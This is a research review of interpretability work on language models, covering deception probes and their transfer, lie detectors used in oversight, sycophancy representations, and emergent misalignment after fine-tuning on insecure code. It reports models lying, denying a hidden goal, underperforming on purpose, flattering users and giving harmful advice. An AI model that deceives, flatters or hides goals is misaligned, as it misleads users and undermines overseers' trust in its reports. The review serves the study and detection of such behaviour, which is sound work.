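In a Gemma 2 9B model trained with rewards for lying to rivals, the probe trained on ally trials scored 0.006 for truth on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the true bit. The second probe also had more training examples, and the bit was in the prompt, so the probe may have read a copy of the input. The paper doesn't claim to explain the 0.374 score, but it shows that a score below 0.5 is not evidence that a model has hidden or discarded the truth.

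Retraining a probe for each condition can mislead in the same way. Across 14 versions of Llama 3.1 8B's system prompt, the paper's retrained probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, while a single fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. An experimenter who saw only the retrained probes' scores might conclude that some prompts reverse the model's representation of truth.

Von Klinski and colleagues built tests for three properties that usually accompany truth:

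| Property | How the test sets it against truth |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | Earlier examples contain wrong answers that a scoring rule rewards, so the false answer becomes more probable |
| A persona's belief | The prompt gives the model a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling it to say so |
| Compliance | The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets; the true answer "(13)" breaks the rule and the false answer "[11]" follows it |

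All eight earlier truth and deception probes the researchers evaluated failed at least one of these tests. The researchers also collected 8,916 answers from three models, half of them given in the voice of 15 characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. When the honest answers came after an ordinary prompt and the false ones after a character's prompt, a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. To rule this out, the researchers also put both answers after the character's prompt, and many of the earlier probes failed in that setup.

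The researchers then trained a new probe on elementary facts, adding examples in which the answer conflicts with an instruction. It passed all three tests and separated the characters' answers best. Because the same researchers designed both the probe and the tests, this result needs to be confirmed on data from elsewhere. The older probes' failures are more informative because they show which properties those probes track instead of truth.

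### Transfer between datasets and styles

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on three kinds of deception in Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The first kind is a false answer given on instruction, the second is deception in role-play, and the third is an answer that contradicts the model's estimated belief. Each probe scored at least 0.98 on its own kind, but transfer was poor:

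| Trained on | Tested on | 4B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed falsehoods | Role-play | 0.512 | 0.460 |
| Instructed falsehoods | Contradicted beliefs | 0.215 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | Instructed falsehoods | 0.874 | 0.774 |
| Role-play | Contradicted beliefs | 0.854 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | Instructed falsehoods | 0.327 | 0.402 |
| Contradicted beliefs | Role-play | 0.488 | 0.502 |

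The score of 0.147 is far below chance, so the probe picked up a signal with the sign reversed. That signal could be a style or a kind of compliance that goes with lying in one dataset and with honesty in the other. The score of 0.502 in the last row is closer to what separate representations would produce, though a probe trained on a narrow dataset could also score that low.

Kumar argues that a poor choice of layer doesn't explain the failures, because retraining the probes at the layer best suited to the test data didn't improve their scores. For the 27B model, however, the layer analysis starts from an average transfer score of 0.602, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.418 average of the six scores in the table.

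The probes also failed when Kumar told the models to answer in different styles. Across eight styles, including a pirate, a child and a robot, the average score for the 27B model fell to 0.485. Adding examples in four of the styles to the training data raised the score on the other four to 0.983, which Kumar takes as proof that narrow training data caused the failure. But in the same experiment, a probe trained without those examples scored 0.921. This experiment used layer 34, while the earlier test used layer 27. Varied training therefore added about 0.06, and most of the recovery from 0.485 came from the change of layer or some other difference between the two experiments.

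In 29 to 41% of Kumar's "deceptive" examples, the model gave the correct answer although the prompt told it to lie. The probes scored these examples just like successful lies:

| Model | AUROC when the model lied | AUROC when it answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The probes evidently respond to the instruction, or to an intention that it creates, regardless of what the model then says. Kumar thinks recognition of the prompt is the more likely explanation. The two groups are imperfectly separated because the sorting depends on whether the exact correct answer appears in the text. For instance, the check counted an answer that set *South Pacific* in "World War II" as a lie because the expected answer was "WWII". Such errors are unlikely to matter much, because a probe that depended on the falsehood itself would still have scored far lower on the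 second group.

### Principal components are not the test

Kumar also concludes that the evidence "decisively" rejects a single direction for deception. Kumar's main test used principal components, the perpendicular axes along which activations vary most. A probe given only the first component scored between 0.61 and 0.80, while one given five scored between 0.91 and 0.99.

But a probe on several components is still one direction. If u₁ to u_k are the components and a₁ to a_k the weights, the score is

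a₁(u₁ · h) + … + a_k(u_k · h) + b = (a₁u₁ + … + a_ku_k) · h + b

The sum in the last pair of brackets is a single vector. Kumar's full linear probe, which scored at least 0.998, also uses a single direction. The experiment therefore measured how many principal components it takes to describe one good direction.

The first principal component can easily miss that direction because it is chosen to capture the most variance, without using the labels. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first varies with a standard deviation of 10 for reasons unrelated to lying. The second averages 4 units higher for lies, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The first principal component is the first entry, which has an AUROC of 0.5, while the second entry has an AUROC of 0.998. This toy model has exactly one direction for lying but would fail Kumar's test.

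A second test in the same paper looked for components that stand out from chance and found none. Kumar subtracted the activation for each honest answer from that for its deceptive partner, and compared the principal components of these differences with those obtained after randomly flipping their signs. But principal components depend on products in which the sign disappears:

(−d)(−d)ᵀ = ddᵀ

The description suggests that each flip applies to a whole difference vector. If so, the flipped data have the same components as the real data, except for the effect of subtracting the mean. Subtracting the mean from the real data removes the average difference between deceptive and honest answers, which is the direction being tested. The flipped data already average near zero, so subtracting their mean removes little. The real components could therefore hardly ever exceed the chance level, which fits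 the reported ratios of real to chance values, all between 0.80 and 1.00.

Of Kumar's results, only the failed transfer bears on whether different kinds of deception share a direction.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe on role-play by Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 0.706 on reports that conceal insider trading, 0.874 on a follow-up in which the model denies the trading, and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. They then searched for the principal components on which a probe trained on role-play would transfer best. Using 8 to 15 of the top 100 components raised the scores on the reports and on underperformance by more than 0.2. Using the same number of components with the highest variance did not help on those two datasets, as expected from the toy example.

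The researchers infer that a small transferable subspace exists, but their search used labels from the test datasets, and they present the result as an upper bound. The search could succeed even if the kinds of deception had nothing in common. A role-play probe gives each component a positive or negative weight, and about half of those signs would match the other dataset by chance, so a search that keeps the matching components would produce a working probe. Five components were selected for more than one dataset, but about three or four would be if the three selections were random and of the same sizes. Repeating the search with shuffled role-play labels would show how much of the gain comes from selection.

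Yoo and Skapars ran one test without this weakness. A language model read examples at the extremes of each component and, without seeing any test data, chose the components that described a general contrast between honesty and deception. A probe on the 19 chosen components scored 0.881 on the insider trading reports, up from 0.706, but only 0.662 on underperformance. This suggests that role-play and insider trading share something that the ordinary probe mixes with surface features. The evidence for a link to underperformance is much weaker.

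### Evidence for a shared signal

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, reports the strongest transfer. Nyoma compared three small models from different families: Qwen2.5 1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2 1.7B. Activations in different models are not directly comparable, so each became a list of its cosines with the activations for 48 fixed prompts:

code(h) = (cos(h, a₁), cos(h, a₂), …, cos(h, a₄₈))

A probe trained on these codes from one model was then tested on another, with the following results:

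| What changed between training and testing | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model family | 0.933 |
| The model family and the way of eliciting the lie | 0.821 |
| The language, from English to Russian, Chinese, Spanish or German | 1.000 |

The model was prompted to lie in two ways, through a role-play in which a fact is wrong and through a bluffing game in which it must make the user believe something false. The most important test is whether a probe trained on one also detects lies in the other, because a probe that only recognizes one prompt's wording would fail it. The bluffing game also let the model invent the false answer.

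Both formats still tell the model that it should say something false. A direction that represents this instruction would transfer between them just as well as a direction for deception, and Kumar's probes appear to have learned something of this kind. The samples were also small, with 24 facts for the comparison across model families. When Nyoma lengthened the honest prompts to match the lying ones, the results across languages and between Qwen and SmolLM2 held, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. Nyoma suspects that Phi-3 reacts unusually to the added filler but leaves that case unresolved.

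Nyoma's direction also failed to control whether the model lied. Adding it to honest answers in Qwen produced no coherent lies in eight attempts, and subtracting it from lies did not restore the truth in any of eight attempts. *Rift* therefore supports the claim that instructed lies share a readable signal, but it provides no evidence that the models use that signal to lie.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) ran a more demanding test of transfer, training probes on contextual falsehoods and testing them on introspective ones, where a model speaks falsely about itself. One test used a model that had been trained to pursue a hidden goal with users on an enterprise plan. The probes separated its false denials of that goal from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.997, and caught 94% of the denials while flagging 2% of honest answers. Because the probes were trained on a different kind of falsehood, this is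 good evidence that the two kinds share a component.

When the conversation concerned users on a free plan, the AUROC for denials of the model's own goal fell to 0.75, and the probes caught only 2% of them. The authors argue that the model may not have believed it had the goal in that setting, and so may not have been lying. The AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behavior. The authors' explanation is plausible and would count in the probes' favor, but it makes the probes' failures hard to identify, because any statement they miss could be a sincere error.

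### Lies that models choose

Monitors are meant for lies that nobody asked for, so the value of the instructed data depends on whether it resembles them. Luikham compared the two in Llama 3.1 70B. The prompt for a spontaneous lie gave the model a fact and an incentive to hide it, without any instruction to deceive, and another language model judged whether the answer was honest. The transfer was lopsided:

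| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous deception | Instructed deception | 0.999 |
| Instructed deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.981 |

A probe trained on instructed lies can rely on traces of the instruction, which are absent when a model lies spontaneously. A probe trained on spontaneous lies must use something else, which also seems to be present in instructed lies. This fits a picture in which the two kinds of lie share one component and instructed lies have another that is specific to instructions. The cosines between the two directions, 0.435 for omission and 0.519 for fabrication, are also consistent with this.

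The shared part was not enough to identify the type of deception. Luikham trained a probe on instructed answers to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. On spontaneous answers, the probe recognized 99.5% of the honest ones but only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions, evidently because it classified most answers as honest. Spontaneous lies may produce a weaker version of the same signal, which falls below the threshold set on instructed lies.

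Steering transferred better when it was used to make the model honest. Luikham subtracted a fabrication direction in the few scenarios where the model had fabricated an answer unprompted. The direction from instructed lies made 97% of those answers honest, and the direction from spontaneous lies made 86% honest. Random directions averaged 35%, which suggests that many of these lies were easy to disrupt, though both real directions clearly did better.

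A detector trained on the wrong kind of lie can also raise too many false alarms. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used lie detectors during training to pick out the answers that deserve a costlier review. They set each detector's threshold to catch a fixed share of the lies, between 60 and 99%. When the detector's training data did not match the data used to train the model, it could flag an impractically large share of honest answers. People or other models had written the lies in the main dataset in advance, so the result doesn't measure how well a detector finds lies that a model chooses to tell. But a developer who can train a detector only on lies that a model was told to tell faces a similar mismatch.

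*AgentDecept* (2026) studies lies told by AI agents that use software tools under pressure. A probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a threshold that flags 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flags 1%. The agent was a Gemini model, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed the transcripts afterward, so the probe cannot have read the agent's intention. The result shows that GLM-4.7-Flash represents falsification in text it reads. This may be useful for auditing, but it isn't evidence of how a model represents its own lies.

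In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, which they need to evaluate detectors. The experiments above illustrate the problem. Instructed lies are labelled according to the prompt, and in Kumar's data more than a quarter of the answers did not match the label. For lies the model chooses to tell, a person or another model has to judge the answer. Luikham's language model judge agreed with a human rater on 85% of fabrications and 82% of omissions in a sample of 120 responses, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.98 on such data is partly matching the judge's mistakes. Smith and colleagues consider several proposed workarounds valuable but think none would be enough alone.

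## Testing whether sycophancy is one behavior inside the model

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a false claim, praising ordinary work or giving up a correct answer because the user doubts it. In a model's early layers, agreeing with a user who is wrong and agreeing with one who is right appear to share one representation. By the middle layers they appear to have separate ones, so whether a test finds one representation or two depends on the layer tested.

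### How researchers divide the term

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) sorts 70 papers by whether the model defers to the user's position or to the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or through tone, framing and omission. Forty-four cover open agreement with a factual error, 12 cover open praise of the user's abilities or work, and one covers implied deference to the user's abilities.

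They also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74 and deferential language 0.21. A single expert's ratings had a reliability of only 0.18, where 1 is perfect, so individual researchers differ considerably on what counts as sycophantic. Benchmark rankings also conflict. SycEval, which tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals, ranks Gemini the most sycophantic model, while ELEPHANT, which covers validation and framing in personal advice, ranks it the least.

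Other researchers divide sycophancy differently. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) groups praise with validation and hedging, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists seven ways a response can endorse the user, including leaving out a caveat or matching the user's certainty. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) measures three facets, but models prompted to be sycophantic scored higher on all of them. Behaviors that increase together in a model's output could still have separate representations, so only experiments on activations can show whether they share one.

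### Two kinds of agreement and one kind of praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. They defined the two kinds of agreement by crossing whether the model repeats the user's claim with whether its answer is true:

| Behavior | User's claim | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 18 − 12 = 5 | 5 |
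| Genuine agreement | 18 − 12 = 6 | 6 |
| Correct disagreement | 18 − 12 = 5 | 6 |
| Incorrect disagreement | 18 − 12 = 6 | 5 |

Sycophantic praise is an exaggerated compliment to the user, such as "You are brilliant", that accompanies any of these answers. The researchers introduced the user as, for example, a mathematics professor, so that praise for simple subtraction was clearly excessive. They also included neutral remarks with similar wording, such as "perfectly adequate", so that the praise direction would not depend only on sentence form.

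The researchers used only questions that the model could answer. Under a neutral prompt, the model had to answer correctly in at least 80% of 50 attempts and assign the correct answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the next most likely answer. The nine datasets covered arithmetic and simple facts, and most were adapted from Marks and Tegmark's sets of true and false statements.

The example answers came from templates, so the model read the sycophantic answers instead of choosing them. The main model, Qwen3 30B, almost never agreed with false claims in these datasets, so its own answers would have supplied few examples of sycophancy.

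For each behavior and layer, the researchers computed nine difference-in-means directions, one per dataset, at the last token of the answer. They scaled the directions to the same length and used singular value decomposition to find their main shared axis. Comparing these axes reduces the influence of any one dataset's wording.

### The split between layers 10 and 25

In layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3 30B, the directions for sycophantic agreement and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. They began to diverge around layer 10, reached a similarity of about 0.07 by layer 25, and partly realigned from layer 30 onward. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both agreement directions at every layer. The same pattern appeared in Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.3 70B.

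Classification accuracy in Llama 3.3 70B also changed with depth. In layers 5 to 20, the directions identified 99.8% of the disagreements but were only 53% accurate at separating sycophantic from genuine agreement, where chance is 50%. In layers 65 to 80, that accuracy rose to 93%.

An AUROC at one early layer could easily hide this failure. Suppose a direction detects agreement perfectly but can't tell the two kinds apart. When the four cells in the table are equally common, two-thirds of the examples that aren't sycophantic agreement are disagreements, which the direction always ranks correctly. The remaining third are genuine agreements, which it ranks correctly half the time. The AUROC is therefore

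2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 0.83

The reported AUROC in layers 5 to 15 was about 0.6 to 0.8, so it requires nothing beyond a general agreement signal.

The number of agreement representations found depended on the layer tested, with one at layer 8 and two at layer 25. The layer 25 result matters more for behavior, because steering also began to work in the later layers, at around layer 20.

### Steering each behavior

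Vennemeyer and colleagues added the directions for sycophantic agreement and praise to increase those behaviors, and subtracted the direction for genuine agreement to reduce it. The table gives the change in the target behavior and the largest change in either of the others, in percentage points averaged over layers. The figure in brackets is the share of layers where the target changed by at least three points and at least three times as much as the others:

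| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 16.6 / 1.0 (54%) | 8.7 / 0.4 (31%) | 9.3 / 0.4 (35%) |
| Qwen3 4B | 10.4 / 1.5 (25%) | 4.1 / 0.2 (17%) | 3.9 / 0.0 (11%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 / 0.6 (41%) | 7.6 / 2.2 (28%) | 38.8 / 7.9 (63%) |

The results for the two kinds of agreement are weaker evidence than they appear, because a single general agreement direction would look just as selective. Before steering, the model agreed with all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. Adding a general agreement direction would therefore increase agreement only with false claims, and subtracting it would mainly reduce agreement with true claims.

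Praise steering is a fairer test. If praise and sycophantic agreement came from a shared tendency to please, adding the praise direction should have increased agreement with false claims, and there was plenty of room for an increase. In the two Qwen models, agreement barely rose.

A harder dataset based on TruthfulQA avoids the limits on agreement. At layer 46 of Qwen3 30B, with a much larger steering strength of 32, the results were:

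| Steering | Agrees with a false claim | Agrees with a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 6.2% |
| Subtract sycophantic agreement | 45.3% | 6.0% |
| Add sycophantic agreement | 52.7% | 6.3% |
| Subtract genuine agreement | 49.6% | 5.3% |
| Add genuine agreement | 50.7% | 9.1% |

Both rates had room to rise or fall here, and each direction mainly changed its own behavior. This is the study's best evidence that the two kinds of agreement can be controlled separately. The effects are small, though, and the 2.9-point gain for genuine agreement falls just short of the three-point threshold used in the other experiment. The researchers also didn't check the model's knowledge in this test, so some agreement with false claims may have been factual error rather than sycophancy.

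In SYCON-Bench, a set of conversations in which users keep pressing a false assumption, the sycophantic agreement direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine agreement direction. The two directions had more similar effects on how often the model reversed its position, adding 0.14 and 0.10 reversals respectively.

### Whether the labels created the split

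Sycophantic and genuine agreement differ only in whether the repeated answer is true. A model that represents agreement and correctness separately would produce the same split without representing sycophancy. Let A be a vector for agreeing with the user and T a vector for giving a true answer. If disagreement and falsehood reverse their signs and the four cells are equally common, the two directions are proportional to

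sycophantic agreement = A − T

genuine agreement = A + T

If A and T are at right angles, the cosine between the two directions depends only on the relative lengths of A and T, by the same formula as for the truth directions of affirmative and negated statements. T is about 7% as long as A when the cosine is 0.99, and about 93% as long when it is 0.07. The split could therefore reflect a correctness signal that strengthens between the early and middle layers while the model keeps one agreement representation throughout.

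The same account explains an erasure test in the study. Removing the directions for one kind of agreement made the other harder to detect in early layers but not in later ones. This is expected if both directions start out nearly A and become perpendicular to each other in later layers.

Some evidence suggests that correctness does not fully explain the split. Truth probes trained on plain statements did little better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies in Llama chat models, although those lies concerned harder questions than 18 − 12. T could also signal that the user is wrong, since an agreeing answer is false exactly when the user's claim is false. To test the correctness explanation, an experimenter could compute a truth direction from the same statements without a user, remove it from both agreement directions, and measure the cosine between them again. A cosine near 1 at layer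 25 would mean that truth accounts for the split.

The separation between praise and agreement doesn't have this problem, because the researchers varied praise independently of correctness. If the two behaviors shared a large component, the cosine between their directions would have been well above 0.2. But a model reading a scripted compliment may not represent any tendency to please, so a shared component could still appear when the model generates flattery itself.

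The type of praise also matters. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, score a response by how far its praise exceeds what the user's contribution and expected ability warrant:

excess praise = max(0, observed praise − warranted praise)

The study scored praise of the person, the process and the outcome separately. In the four models tested, most excess praise was for the outcome, such as calling the user's argument strong. Excess praise was also concentrated in questions without a clear answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 41.9% of responses about moral reasoning, compared with 0.3% of those about chemistry.

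The earlier experiment mainly tested compliments about the user or the question, all in factual tasks, and its steering test measured praise by having the model complete "you are" with an adjective. Calling a moral argument strong is a different kind of praise, much closer to agreement. The low cosine similarity is therefore good evidence that models separate personal compliments from factual agreement, but they may not separate the most common kind of excessive praise from agreement.

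### Other splits within sycophancy

Ye and colleagues' taxonomy groups users who propose a wrong answer with users who only ask "Are you sure?", since either can make the model openly abandon a correct answer. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that the model's responses to these two kinds of pressure rely on partly different components. They used science questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly until the user stated a wrong opinion, so the model produced the sycophantic answers itself.

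The researchers copied activations from the run without an opinion into the run with one, and measured how much of the original answer returned:

share restored = (patched − sycophantic) / (original − sycophantic)

Each term is the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the sycophantic one. Copying the last token's activation began to restore the original answer around layer 12, but the model didn't retrieve an answer until layer 17. A stated opinion therefore affects the model's computation several layers before it changes the answer.

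They then repeated the test on attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention. Of the ten early heads with the largest effects, eight were also in the top ten when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, and eight when the opinion came in a second turn. Only four were in the top ten when the user just expressed doubt, but that is still far more than the 0.2 expected by chance among the 544 heads in those layers, so the two mechanisms overlap. Several heads specific to doubt carried the original correct answer, apparently to suppress it.

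Disabling a small set of the opinion heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the signal was spread over more heads. The experiment used only wrong opinions, so it doesn't show whether the same heads also carry genuine agreement.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, instead divided sycophancy by motive into warmth, seeking approval and avoiding conflict. They gave Gemma 2 9B a persona for each motive in 948 situations, and probes separated the three perfectly from layer 14 onward. They examined no earlier layers, so the result can't show where the split first appears. The probes may also have detected the persona instructions rather than the motives. Without personas, probes still reached 96.7% accuracy, although the authors acknowledge that wording differences between the situations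 could explain this.

The three motives also shared a dominant direction and differed only along directions where activations varied less. This fits a representation with a shared part and type-specific parts. But every persona prompt asked for some form of accommodation and the neutral baseline did not, so the shared part could represent the instruction to accommodate.

Evidence that sycophancy has a usable direction is mixed. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no usable direction for giving way under pushback. It also describes work by Baez and colleagues that separated factual from opinion sycophancy by transferring probes and steering vectors. One behavior can dominate a dataset labelled "sycophancy". In the graded responses of *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), the average flattery score rose from 1.20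 at the neutral level to the maximum of 4.00 at the first sycophantic level, so a direction computed from those responses could largely represent flattery.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tests for sycophancy without relying on which view is true. It presents the model with a user who holds one view, then a user who holds the opposite view, and counts the topic as sycophantic if the model agrees with each more than 60% of the time. On cats versus dogs, the model agreed with one side 100% of the time and the other 95%. On the shape of the Earth, it agreed with one side 0% of the time and the other 100%. The study's steering direction captured agreement in general instead of sycophancy specifically, as expected if the model represents agreement independently of whether the user is right.

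## Cases where the model groups what people keep apart

Merging occurs when a model has one representation for things that people regard as separate. For example, a steering direction built for sycophancy can control agreement in general. The most studied example is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on examples of one narrow fault, such as insecure code, begins to misbehave on questions unrelated to code.

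### The original experiment and later replications

In a 2025 paper, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The fine-tuned model's answers to unrelated questions sometimes included instructions for users to electrocute themselves or suggestions to make quick money through violence.

Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had preregistered. Betley and colleagues selected the eight because the answers were interesting, so 6% is the fairer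 estimate of how far the effect spreads.

In the most informative control, the training data presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the flawed code alone can't explain the effect. The two datasets differ mainly in what they imply about the assistant's intentions.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the GPT-4o result and repeated the experiment on 12 open models. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both training runs after learning to write insecure code. Training on bad medical advice made all 12 models misaligned, but many of the test questions concerned safety and harm, so this result is weaker evidence that misalignment spreads to unrelated behavior.

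The security-course control may not hold in smaller models. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% when the same code was framed as educational. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports that the effect is sensitive to surface features of the training data. Differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once.

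### Directions shared across fine-tuned models

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) computed the mean difference in activations between a fine-tuned model's misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction to the original model made it misaligned, and removing it from several models fine-tuned on other data made them more aligned. Cosine similarities between directions from models trained on different kinds of bad advice were mostly above 0.8. But the direction came from a model that was already broadly misaligned, so the misaligned answers used to compute it may have included several kinds of fault.

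Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, started from sparse autoencoder features. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong answers in eight areas, including health, law and mathematics. They then searched for the features behind the change:

1. They measured each feature's average activity on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning.
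2. They kept the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most.
3. They added each one to the original model, allowing at most 10% incoherent answers, and recorded how much misalignment it caused.
4. They subtracted the strongest features from the misaligned models to see whether normal behavior returned.

The strongest feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in models fine-tuned on different subjects. The rise in its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This result somewhat overstates the feature's accuracy, because the researchers picked the feature from a ranking based on many of the same models.

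Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search on four open models fine-tuned on bad medical, legal and security advice. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one feature that responds to attempts to unlock an "evil" assistant produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, while the fine-tuned versions gave them at most 35% of the time. As a control in three of the models, they also steered with features picked at random from the same pool, which held the features that fine-tuning had changed most. At their best setting, the random features averaged at most 0.2% misaligned answers, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for the chosen ones. Only 20% of the chosen features caused misalignment.

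Subtracting one Gemma 2 9B feature cut the misalignment rate to about 1% in the medical, legal and security models, but subtracting the feature that caused the most misalignment did not restore normal behavior across all three. Several features can therefore produce misalignment, and a given fine-tuned model may rely on only some of them.

### A category for the kind of speaker

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker during pretraining on large amounts of text. When fine-tuning rewards insecure code, strengthening the representation of a malicious or reckless speaker makes that code more probable. That representation also affects answers about medicine, money and ethics. The model may therefore group a software flaw with bad medical advice because the same kind of speaker would produce both, although people separate them by subject.

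The security-course control fits this account, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose that the odds of a malicious author start at 1 to 1,000, and that a malicious author is five times as likely as a helpful one to supply flawed code without a warning. After n independent examples,

odds of a malicious author = (1/1,000) × 5ⁿ

After six examples, the odds are about 16 to 1. If the user asked for flawed code for a class, a helpful author is just as likely to supply it, so the factor is 1 and the odds don't change. Fine-tuning could have a similar effect by strengthening whichever representation best predicts the training answers, though it doesn't perform this calculation.

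Nadaf tested whether such a representation exists before the harmful fine-tuning. Qwen2.5 14B read identical answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the same speaker as carefully cautious. The differences in activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains, one of which was code. For two subspaces with k perpendicular unit vectors each, u and v, the overlap is

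overlap = (1/k) × the sum of (uᵢ · vⱼ)² over all pairs

The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and about k/n for random k-dimensional subspaces of an n-dimensional space. The four subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, compared with 0.0008 expected by chance. This result is less striking because every domain used the same contrast between reckless and cautious speakers. Subspaces for writing style, built in the same way, had an even higher overlap of 0.801.

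The interventions are better evidence. Removing the shared subspace throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding the shared subspace to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%, while adding a random vector of the same length had no effect. But removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow fault. The removal may have kept the model from learning from bad answers at all, so it doesn't show that the narrow fault and the broad misbehavior normally share a representation. The evidence also comes from one model and one independent author.

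### Other explanations for the spread

A general habit of giving wrong answers can't easily explain the pattern of misalignment and factual errors in language models, because it should make both increase together. Schreiber and Goldstein found at least one of these problems in 15 code-trained runs, but only five had both. In GPT-4o, adding the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while adding a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors.

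Fine-tuning might instead weaken a model's existing safety training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that alignment depends on directions shared across subjects, so damage in one area spreads to others. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models that were best aligned at the start deteriorated most, which fits this account, although those models also had the most alignment to lose. But Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so loss of safety training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

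*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues) proposes that emergent misalignment may occur because features overlap in activation space. Training that strengthens one feature also strengthens harmful features that point in similar directions. If so, the model need not have a category for malicious speakers, because two features can point in similar directions without representing the same thing.

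The broad solution may also be easier to learn than the narrow one, as Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules and found no strong case of a model that fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned. Schreiber and Goldstein, however, could often avoid the misalignment by stopping training early. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned after training on code, an earlier version of the model had learned at least 90% of the task without significant misalignment. The two findings are compatible if the broad solution mainly helps with the last part of the task. Ease of learning explains why training selects a direction but not what that direction represents, which could still be a kind of speaker.

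### Evidence for several kinds of misalignment

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared misalignment directions across datasets with different formats. They rewrote advice as code functions that return the same content, and computed a direction from each fine-tuned model:

| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
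| OLMo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |

The direction for bad medical advice was closer to the direction for strange taste in music than to the direction for the same medical content written as code. The direction evidently depends on format as well as on the kind of fault, so the high cosine similarities between advice datasets may overstate how much different kinds of misalignment have in common.

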